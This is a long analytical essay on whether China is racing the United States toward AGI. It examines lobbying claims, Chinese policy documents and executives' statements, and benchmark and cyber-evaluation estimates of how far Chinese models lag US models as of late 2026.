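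In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman's interest in the money is a reason to check the claim, but a stronger reason to doubt it is that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could still find no sign of such a project eight years later.

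In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, used the argument against it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The plausibility of that forecast depends on how long the tests would have taken and how far behind Chinese developers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but that doesn't show that the China argument was decisive, because the industry also made more conventional economic arguments about innovation, as Responsible Statecraft notes. Still, Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that officials who favour regulation change their minds when he brings up China.

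OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every policy proposal, from faster construction of data centres to more AI in government and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", which is close to the target of world-leading AI by 2030 in China's 2017 plan. But a Chinese wish to lead in AI does not by itself show that American developers need what OpenAI requested, such as free use of copyrighted books.

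### Interests on both sides

The lobbying record makes it reasonable to ask for better evidence when a company warns about China, but it can't show whether the warning is correct, because companies can also profit from true warnings. Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. According to Transformer, the fund manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. He may have used the essay to advertise the fund, or he may have started the fund because he believes what he wrote.

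A better test is whether people who warn about China also support policies that would cost them money. Export controls are a poor example for Anthropic, because it competes with Chinese models. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei said selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD and has chips to sell, saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests is a better example, because its own models could fail, though a large company can more easily afford the testing than a small competitor can.

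In September 2026 Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Altman publicly agreed. A day after Amodei spoke, Trump played down the need for checks because he feared losing America's edge over China, adding that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Asking for a slowdown commits the executives to little until somebody imposes one, so their sincerity is hard to judge. But the idea that companies supply the race story and politicians repeat it does not explain why a president used it against the companies' own leaders. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the framing comes largely from treating AI as a security issue, which state actors and policy commentators do for their own reasons.

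The sceptics have funders and affiliations too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The same foundation funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy towards China, so it is hard to explain each side's conclusions simply by who funded them. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), whose editors expect the race to intensify, also lists Open Philanthropy as a donor. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

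Other sceptics have commercial or professional reasons to prefer calmer relations. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* mentions its writer's 35 years of helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China. Concordia AI works on international AI safety, which is easier when governments cooperate. The Chinese state has a larger stake than any of them, because Americans who stop believing in a race may also stop supporting export controls. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online retold a WIRED investigation in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026). WIRED had reported that Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund that technology investors finance, was spreading fear of China. The story isn't wrong just because it is useful to Beijing, as Altman's claim wasn't wrong just because he was seeking funding.

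Defenders of the claim about interested parties must show more than that companies benefited. They need cases in which promoters went beyond the available evidence, as Altman apparently did in 2017, and some sign that officials believed in a race because of those promoters. Officials could also have come to believe in one by reading China's 2017 plan or watching Chinese models improve. Even a complete history of the lobbying could show only why Americans came to believe in a race. To call the race a fiction, Ó hÉigeartaigh must also show that China has a different goal, which requires evidence from China.

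## What the Chinese state and Chinese companies say they want

The Chinese leadership usually announces a broad direction in a plan or at a meeting. Ministries and local governments then turn it into programmes, and Party newspapers explain what the leaders meant. The leaders' wording matters because lower-level officials use it to decide what to fund. Three policy documents and one meeting between 2017 and 2026 bear most directly on whether the state is seeking AGI.

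### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for AI with three deadlines. China should keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), DigiChina's full translation of the plan, is most precise about the size of the industry. The core AI business should exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) in 2030.

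The planners called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage, but their aim in competing was to improve manufacturing, public services, policing and defence. They admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The planners promised less money than their language suggests. In the chapter on funding, they named no sum and expected the market to do most of the investing under government guidance. For research, they added one new state megaproject on basic theory and otherwise relied on existing science programmes. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts spending on the megaproject at only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. The planners were more specific about who would run the plan. A leading group on science reform would coordinate the work, and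 the Ministry of Science and Technology would open an office to carry it out.

Analysts disagree about whether the 2017 plan mentions AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the strongest case that Beijing wants AGI, quotes a phrase from the plan about mathematical models and theory for general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The newsletter High Capacity notes that the 2017 phrase occurs once, in passing, which could reconcile the two accounts. None of the 2017 plan's targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030 mentions AGI.

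### A term with two meanings

In the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence" and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of usable for many purposes. An official who writes the phrase could mean a machine that matches human intellect, or just a program that can do many different tasks.

The ambiguity became important in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when the Politburo, the Party's leading body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. ChinaTalk tracked how officials interpreted the call. A couple of months later, a commentary in the Party newspaper People's Daily referred to the meeting, contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and said the general kind was still at an early stage. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included the term in a funding round, alongside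 the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were data centres with 1,024 AI chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Anyone aiming for AGI in the American sense would have planned on a larger scale, so the modest reading was probably right in 2023.

### Xi's study session and AI Plus

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, an outside expert gives a lecture and Xi Jinping then sets out what he wants. The sessions show his priorities but don't allocate money. At this session, Xi made the remarks about closing the gap that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra later quoted to the Senate. He also asked for progress in basic theory, methods and tools, for AI software and hardware under China's own control, and for companies to lead joint research with universities.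 According to High Capacity, he called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new industrial transformation, but he did not mention AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless interprets the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. This is a weak inference, since almost any ambitious remark about AI would count as an endorsement by that standard. The choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is more interesting. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng takes AGI to mean a machine that can cope with its physical surroundings and with people, instead of only processing data. Xi has therefore heard from at least one scientist who takes AGI seriously, though we don't know whether Xi was persuaded.

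Four months later, the State Council issued its guidance on the AI Plus Initiative, which sets a target for applications such as smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan* describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy, which overstates its scope.

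Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the guidance. The Jamestown Foundation reaches its different conclusion by counting what it calls "AGI-adjacent" capabilities, including foundation models for science, companies organised around AI from the start, and agents in public administration. Such projects do need strong general models, which supports the Foundation's argument that adoption and frontier research help each other. But officials could meet the adoption rate set by the State Council without anyone in China getting closer to AGI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, compared AI in People's Daily to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

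### Half a sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in China's national plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, up from six in the 2021 plan (DigiChina, *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). One of them concerns AGI. After encouraging innovation in AI agents, robots and other fields, the planners write that China will be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that this is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages.

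Translators differ on the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Johanna Costigan, in the same DigiChina forum, renders it as "general-purpose AI". Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses "artificial general intelligence" in its English report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Qian argues that the modest reading was safe in 2017 but has become hard to defend. In the next sentence, the planners promote "general-purpose large models" under a separate name, so they must have meant something else by *tongyong rengong zhineng*. That is good evidence that they meant more than better chatbots. It doesn't show how much more, and a promise to explore pathways doesn't commit anyone to a route or a date.

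The plan assigns most of its money and officials to other things. The planners promise national computing hubs, government purchases of computing services, cheaper computing for small companies and larger tax deductions for corporate research. A box on AI Plus covers science, industry, consumer products, welfare, government and international cooperation. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes incentives that support these plans. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. These incentives reward companies for buying Chinese technology, whatever they use it for.

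Readers of the plan disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" on AI. Chorzempa notices military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition", and sees striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other frontier fields. Both readings are defensible, because the planners are combative about technology in general and reserved about AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, omits AGI. Costigan infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent.

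Chinese leaders said even less about superintelligence in 2026. In September, the American account of Xi's visit to Washington used "super intelligence" as a name for AI. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about the term, politely declined to adopt it. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the spokesperson's reply that China respected the American choice and that the two sides could seek consensus as the technology developed. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi had called for open-source development and for AI that always remains under human control. His call for human control may reflect a wider concern with preserving human judgment and power, not just the fear of superintelligence it seems to express. A contributor to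 DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* points to an essay on this wider concern, published the day before in the Party's top theory journal.

### What the companies' leaders want

Several Chinese executives are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and his laboratory has bet on three routes to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodality (models that also handle images and sound). Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), described research on superintelligence and how to align it, with the aim of leading the world.

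In early 2025, Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made a commercial argument for building an AI that could do more than 80 percent of what people can do. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, he said, so such an AI would create the largest industry in the world. In September 2025 he called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. That statement is an exception to the blogger jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

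Executives have reasons to exaggerate. Zhipu's chief executive, for example, explained his company's path to AGI in an interview just before its shares went on sale. Liang's statements are more convincing because his own hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, so for years he had no outside investors to impress. That had changed by October 2026, when DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

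Others in the industry want something else or doubt that AGI is near. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, has said that nobody knows how to reach it. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans. According to Qian, many Chinese specialists in AI governance still believe that DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, are the only Chinese laboratories trying to build AGI.

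A company's work can matter more than its founder's description of it. Chinese competitors regard MiniMax as purely commercial, although its chief executive has compared the road to AGI to the Long March. In February 2026 the company claimed that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. Qian points out that American laboratories would call this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. The Wire China, which had published Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's sceptical essay, later ran the opposite argument, that the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had shocked people who took Beijing's focus on adoption to mean that Chinese laboratories weren't working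 at the frontier. The strength of these models refutes that inference, but it doesn't show that the state shares the founders' goal.

### AGI with a body

The Chinese state funds some people who openly seek AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries, in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. It aims to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which would be AGI by any reasonable definition. The institute is the best piece of evidence in the Jamestown Foundation's analysis.

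The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, is sceptical that larger language models will achieve general intelligence. He thinks a machine must learn as people do, by acting in the physical world and interacting with others, and must acquire its own values by following human examples. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also considers robots crucial, but he expects large models to remain the foundation.

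Qian finds a common design behind many such proposals. A model that can see, hear and read serves as the brain, a "world model" lets it predict what its actions will do, and a robot body lets it act. The results then become training data for the next version. American laboratories mostly hope to create a similar loop in software, by having AI write code and run experiments, which could go much faster because physical actions take time. A government that funds the physical route is seeking AGI, but it is not necessarily hurrying to be first. Qian suggests that the slower timetable suits China because its supply of chips may improve in the meantime.

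Local governments have also promoted AGI. In May 2023 the city of Beijing promised to explore new paths toward it through robotics and brain-inspired systems, in words that resemble the national plan of 2026. Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions for general AI, and Shanghai divided the field into five subfields. But ChinaTalk notes that the detailed provisions of such local policies emphasise healthcare, urban management and self-driving cars. Scientists have an incentive to link AGI to practical applications like these. Qian describes state-backed laboratories using the AI Plus slogan to justify AGI research, and in October 2026 Zhu himself presented the initiative to the public in People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026).

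### The believer and the sceptic

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. Each has an answer to almost everything the other brings up:

| Evidence | Who must explain it away | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Politburo called for *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023 | Sceptic | Party media used the term for general-purpose AI |
| Liang met the premier and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's success | Sceptic | Hardware makers got the best seats, and the next work report stayed with applications |
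| The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years | Sceptic | The money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials |
| Founders name AGI as their goal | Sceptic | Other executives doubt it, and Chinese investors want quick returns |
| Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang rejected "unrestrained international competition" | Believer | He didn't want to alarm the Americans |
| Baidu waited months for permission to release its chatbot in 2023 | Believer | A government can believe in AGI and still be cautious |
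| Nobody in China had built a cluster of 100,000 chips | Believer | Export controls kept chips scarce |

The believer could use the same answer given about Ding to dismiss any sign of restraint as diplomacy. The sceptic similarly tends to attribute every investment to ordinary economic ambition, but can at least point to where the money went.

The believer and the sceptic can make different predictions about clusters. If a shortage of chips were the only problem, Chinese companies would concentrate the chips they had. The sceptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips or more in 2024 alone, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners scattered them across small data centres, many of which stood partly idle. The sceptic concludes that nobody in China was willing to bet on AGI at that scale. The believer turns instead to state investment in chipmaking, which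 the sceptic says could equally serve economic or military purposes.

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, and that the believer's best argument was the momentum DeepSeek had created. But its definition of "AGI-pilled" favoured the sceptic. Chinese leaders counted only if they were convinced that AI surpassing people at essentially every mental task is likely within years and worth huge investment now. A government that wanted AGI and worked steadily towards it, but expected it to take decades, would not meet that definition.

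Some of the sceptic's evidence is also out of date. The sceptic joked that AI Plus meant AI plus anything except AGI, but a year later the planners put both AI Plus and AGI into the same Five-Year Plan. At the time of the joke, no major Chinese start-up except perhaps DeepSeek was worth more than $3.3 billion. DeepSeek has since sought several times that amount in a single funding round. The sceptic's points about what the government tells officials to do have held up better.

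### Would a serious state pool its chips?

ChinaTalk ended the debate by saying it would change its view if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and also changed their tone. Transformer makes the same point alongside comments from Matt Sheehan, calling centralised compute a necessary condition for a serious state-led AGI effort of the kind Silicon Valley imagines. Centralising compute would be better evidence of the state's priorities than statements are, because hospitals, factories and other laboratories can't use the chips that the state gives to one laboratory.

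China is pooling computing power to spread it among many users, not to concentrate it in an AGI project, which would take it away from most of them. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, explains this as an attempt to get more out of existing hardware by sending work to underused data centres. She cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that only about 28 percent of Chinese computing has moved to the cloud, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. According to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), officials and engineers presented a decades-long project in July 2026 to join the country's computing resources into one grid, so that using AI would be as easy as switching on a light.

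Two details of the plan could become signs of a state push to build frontier models. The planners promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a laboratory would need to train such a model. A working national scheduling system would also make it easier for Beijing to reserve capacity for a favoured project. But a feasibility study does not commit the planners to building a cluster, and a grid of distant data centres is poorly suited to training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

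By early December 2026 there was still no public sign that the state had concentrated chips in a few frontier laboratories. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that on 6 December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed the lack of computing power. His complaint shows that at least one leading developer was not getting the chips it wanted. It would be stronger evidence against concentration if DeepSeek and Zhipu had said the same, because a state that favoured a few laboratories would leave others short of chips.

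The test detects only a national project like the Manhattan Project, and a country can race without one. The American government has not pooled chips for OpenAI or Anthropic, yet critics of the race premise agree that those companies are racing. The test might also miss a state that, like Zhu, expected AGI to come from robots and spent its money on robot bodies and training grounds. The absence of pooling is therefore strong evidence against a crash programme to build AGI from large language models, but weaker evidence about other kinds of racing.

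### What documents can reveal, and about whom

China's public plans instruct officials, companies and banks, so they have to be reasonably accurate about what the leadership wants these groups to do. If the leadership wanted the whole country to mobilise for AGI, it would have to say so, and it has told the country to adopt AI instead. The plans cannot rule out a secret programme, however, because a small classified project would need no public announcement. How much that possibility matters depends on the resources AGI requires. A team of a few hundred researchers can stay hidden, but if a project took a large share of China's best chips, other laboratories would notice the shortage.

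Documents can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. Qian warns that Western analysts are searching for words that Chinese researchers have little reason to use. A laboratory that wants state money describes its work as AI Plus, and one that wants investors calls the same work AGI.

"China" may not want any single thing. ChinaTalk concluded that the country is not a monolith, because founders dream of AGI, officials want practical results and investors waver. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism". Sun says the state does not direct firms to build specific models but makes it cheaper for them to follow its priorities. Scientists also influence the state. Qian traces phrases in the 2026 plan to speeches leading AI scientists gave in the previous two years, so the line on AGI may reflect their lobbying as much as any decision by Xi.

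The Jamestown Foundation sees far more coordination, with the Party mobilising ministries, laboratories and companies together under what it calls a "new national system". The Party certainly has the power to do this. It brought the technology industry under control a few years ago, and private companies have little protection against a change of policy. But having that power doesn't mean the Party has decided to use it. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the leaders of Chinese laboratories said at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models, even as press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would be an early sign that the state had begun to treat frontier models as strategic assets, a change that the laboratories' founders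 might be among the last to learn about.

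## How far behind Chinese developers are in chips, money and models

The race premise also depends on how close Chinese developers are to the American frontier. In the second half of 2026, estimates of the gap ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. Much of the spread comes from different ways of measuring it.

### Counting the months

The lag is usually measured as the time between the first US model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to reach it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it for open-weight models, using a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons between old and new models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

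On 3 December Raschka put the same model three months behind, although nothing about it had changed. This figure measures a different gap, the time since closed models reached the level of today's best open one, so it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. By 3 December it stood at 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 had meanwhile moved the frontier to 368. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, and counting to that date gives a third possible figure of 52 days.

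The research group Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every day since 2023, using its own index of capabilities. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and looks back to the last time the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

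Small errors in a model's score can shift its estimated lag by months. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, a score of 145, with a confidence interval from 140 to 153. The bottom of that interval is below the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and the top is above that of GPT-5, from August 2025. Qwen3-Max could have been eight months behind or not behind at all. The average lag across many models is more reliable than the lag for any one of them.

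### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated lag depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the choice of dates. In results DeepSeek published in spring 2026, its V4 Pro model matched US models that were about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing models, ran its own evaluation and found a lag of about eight months (CAISI 2026).

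The two results are compatible. V4 Pro did almost as well as the best US models on well-known public tests. It answered 90 percent of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, against 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 91 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It fell much further behind on tests that developers could not have practised on. In PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against 78 for GPT-5.5 and 60 for Opus 4.6. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 percent against 79 and 63.

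CAISI combined such results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts every model on one scale. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half.

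CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's as an estimate of general ability. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It does have a stake in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls.

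Estimates also differ for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, matched it with the more recent GPT-5.4.

| Chinese model | Who measured, and on what | Similar US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, on benchmarks it selected | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
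| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on the Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, on 9 benchmarks, some unpublished | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on the Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity only | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

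*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, supports the same conclusion. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Estimates of a two- or three-month lag are probably based mostly on public benchmarks.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compares the best US and Chinese models on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The US lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, and was 2.7 percent in March 2026. The Index's 2026 edition concluded that the gap had effectively closed. But a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points on Arena's scale, which means that voters still prefer the US model around 56 percent of the time. Both models can answer most of the voters' questions well, so the votes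 are a poor measure of performance on the hardest research or programming tasks, where a lead would matter most in a race to AGI.

Many estimates also measure the lag of open models rather than Chinese ones. Epoch AI noted that the two were nearly the same because almost all leading Chinese models were open-weight while the leading US models were closed. The two groups now overlap less. The best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, about three months further back than Kimi, so China leads among open models. But Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that the company claimed performance to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. If independent tests confirm this, the Chinese lag is shorter than the open-weight lag.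 Until then, it is a developer's own claim, like DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro.

These figures all depend on release dates. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in March and releases it in June, while a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The public lag is two months, but the private lag, measured from when each model was finished, is five. The two lags would be equal if both companies held their models back equally long. But a Chinese laboratory trying to win customers has little reason to wait, while an American one may want months for safety tests or may use its best model internally first. The private lag, which nobody outside the companies can measure, matters more to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, because AI research depends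 on the models laboratories can run themselves.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China has caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and Sol.

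Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* recounts his argument under a headline that puts the gap at a couple of weeks. The general scores don't support a gap that short. Anthropic had released Fable 5 about five weeks before K3, and K3 did not match it, so the lag must have been longer than that. Raschka puts it at 95 days when the weights came out.

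The gap was wider in cybersecurity. A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint British and American evaluation. The testers asked K3 to build a working attack for each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 made progress on many but never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result. The best US models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already break into a small, badly defended network on its own.

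The evaluators could run only a few of their benchmarks on K3, and its overall cyber score comes only from the Chrome test. They also switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what American developers can do with their models rather than what customers can do.

In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Later measurements are at or below the low end of that range. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to a set of cybersecurity benchmarks and put GLM-5.3, the successor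 to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

A model half a year behind can still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Cyber scores may also become a less reliable measure of Chinese models' abilities, because Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training.

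Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It came closer to the top than any earlier open-weight model. At its launch, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all with 53. Moonshot improved its position considerably in three months, though the American companies released stronger models within weeks.

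### Shorter than in 2023, with no clear trend since early 2025

The lag is clearly shorter than it was in 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers took 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. No measurement since 2023 shows a lag near five years, although DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes a fall from "up to five years" to a few months.

The later trend is harder to establish. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the widest gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched a US model almost ten months old. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Both can be right, because V3 answered directly while R1 adopted the step-by-step method of OpenAI's recent o1. The measured lag can therefore shrink by half a year in a few weeks when a Chinese laboratory adopts a new technique, and grow just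 as abruptly when an American laboratory finds the next one.

Since then, the lag has grown on some measures and shrunk on others. Epoch AI's overview page, *Open-weight models*, lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Cybersecurity improved on the British measure. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, a change probably within the method's margin of error. Ahmed's report in late November of a possible nine-month lag concerned fears about the future as well as current scores. A reasonable summary for December 2026 is a lag of two to four months on popular public benchmarks and six to eight on tests that are private or unusually hard.

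Measuring the gap in months can also obscure how large the difference in ability is. Epoch AI tested how well models reason about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. If progress was steady, that lag amounted to about 36 percentage points.

### Does distillation flatter the scores?

American companies say that Chinese laboratories have kept close partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies, attributing about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies by their IP addresses, account details and patterns of use, and that the requests targeted Claude's strengths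 in coding, reasoning and tool use.

The companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge in a September 2025 *Nature* paper, writing that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. That reply covers V3 and R1, not the later models.

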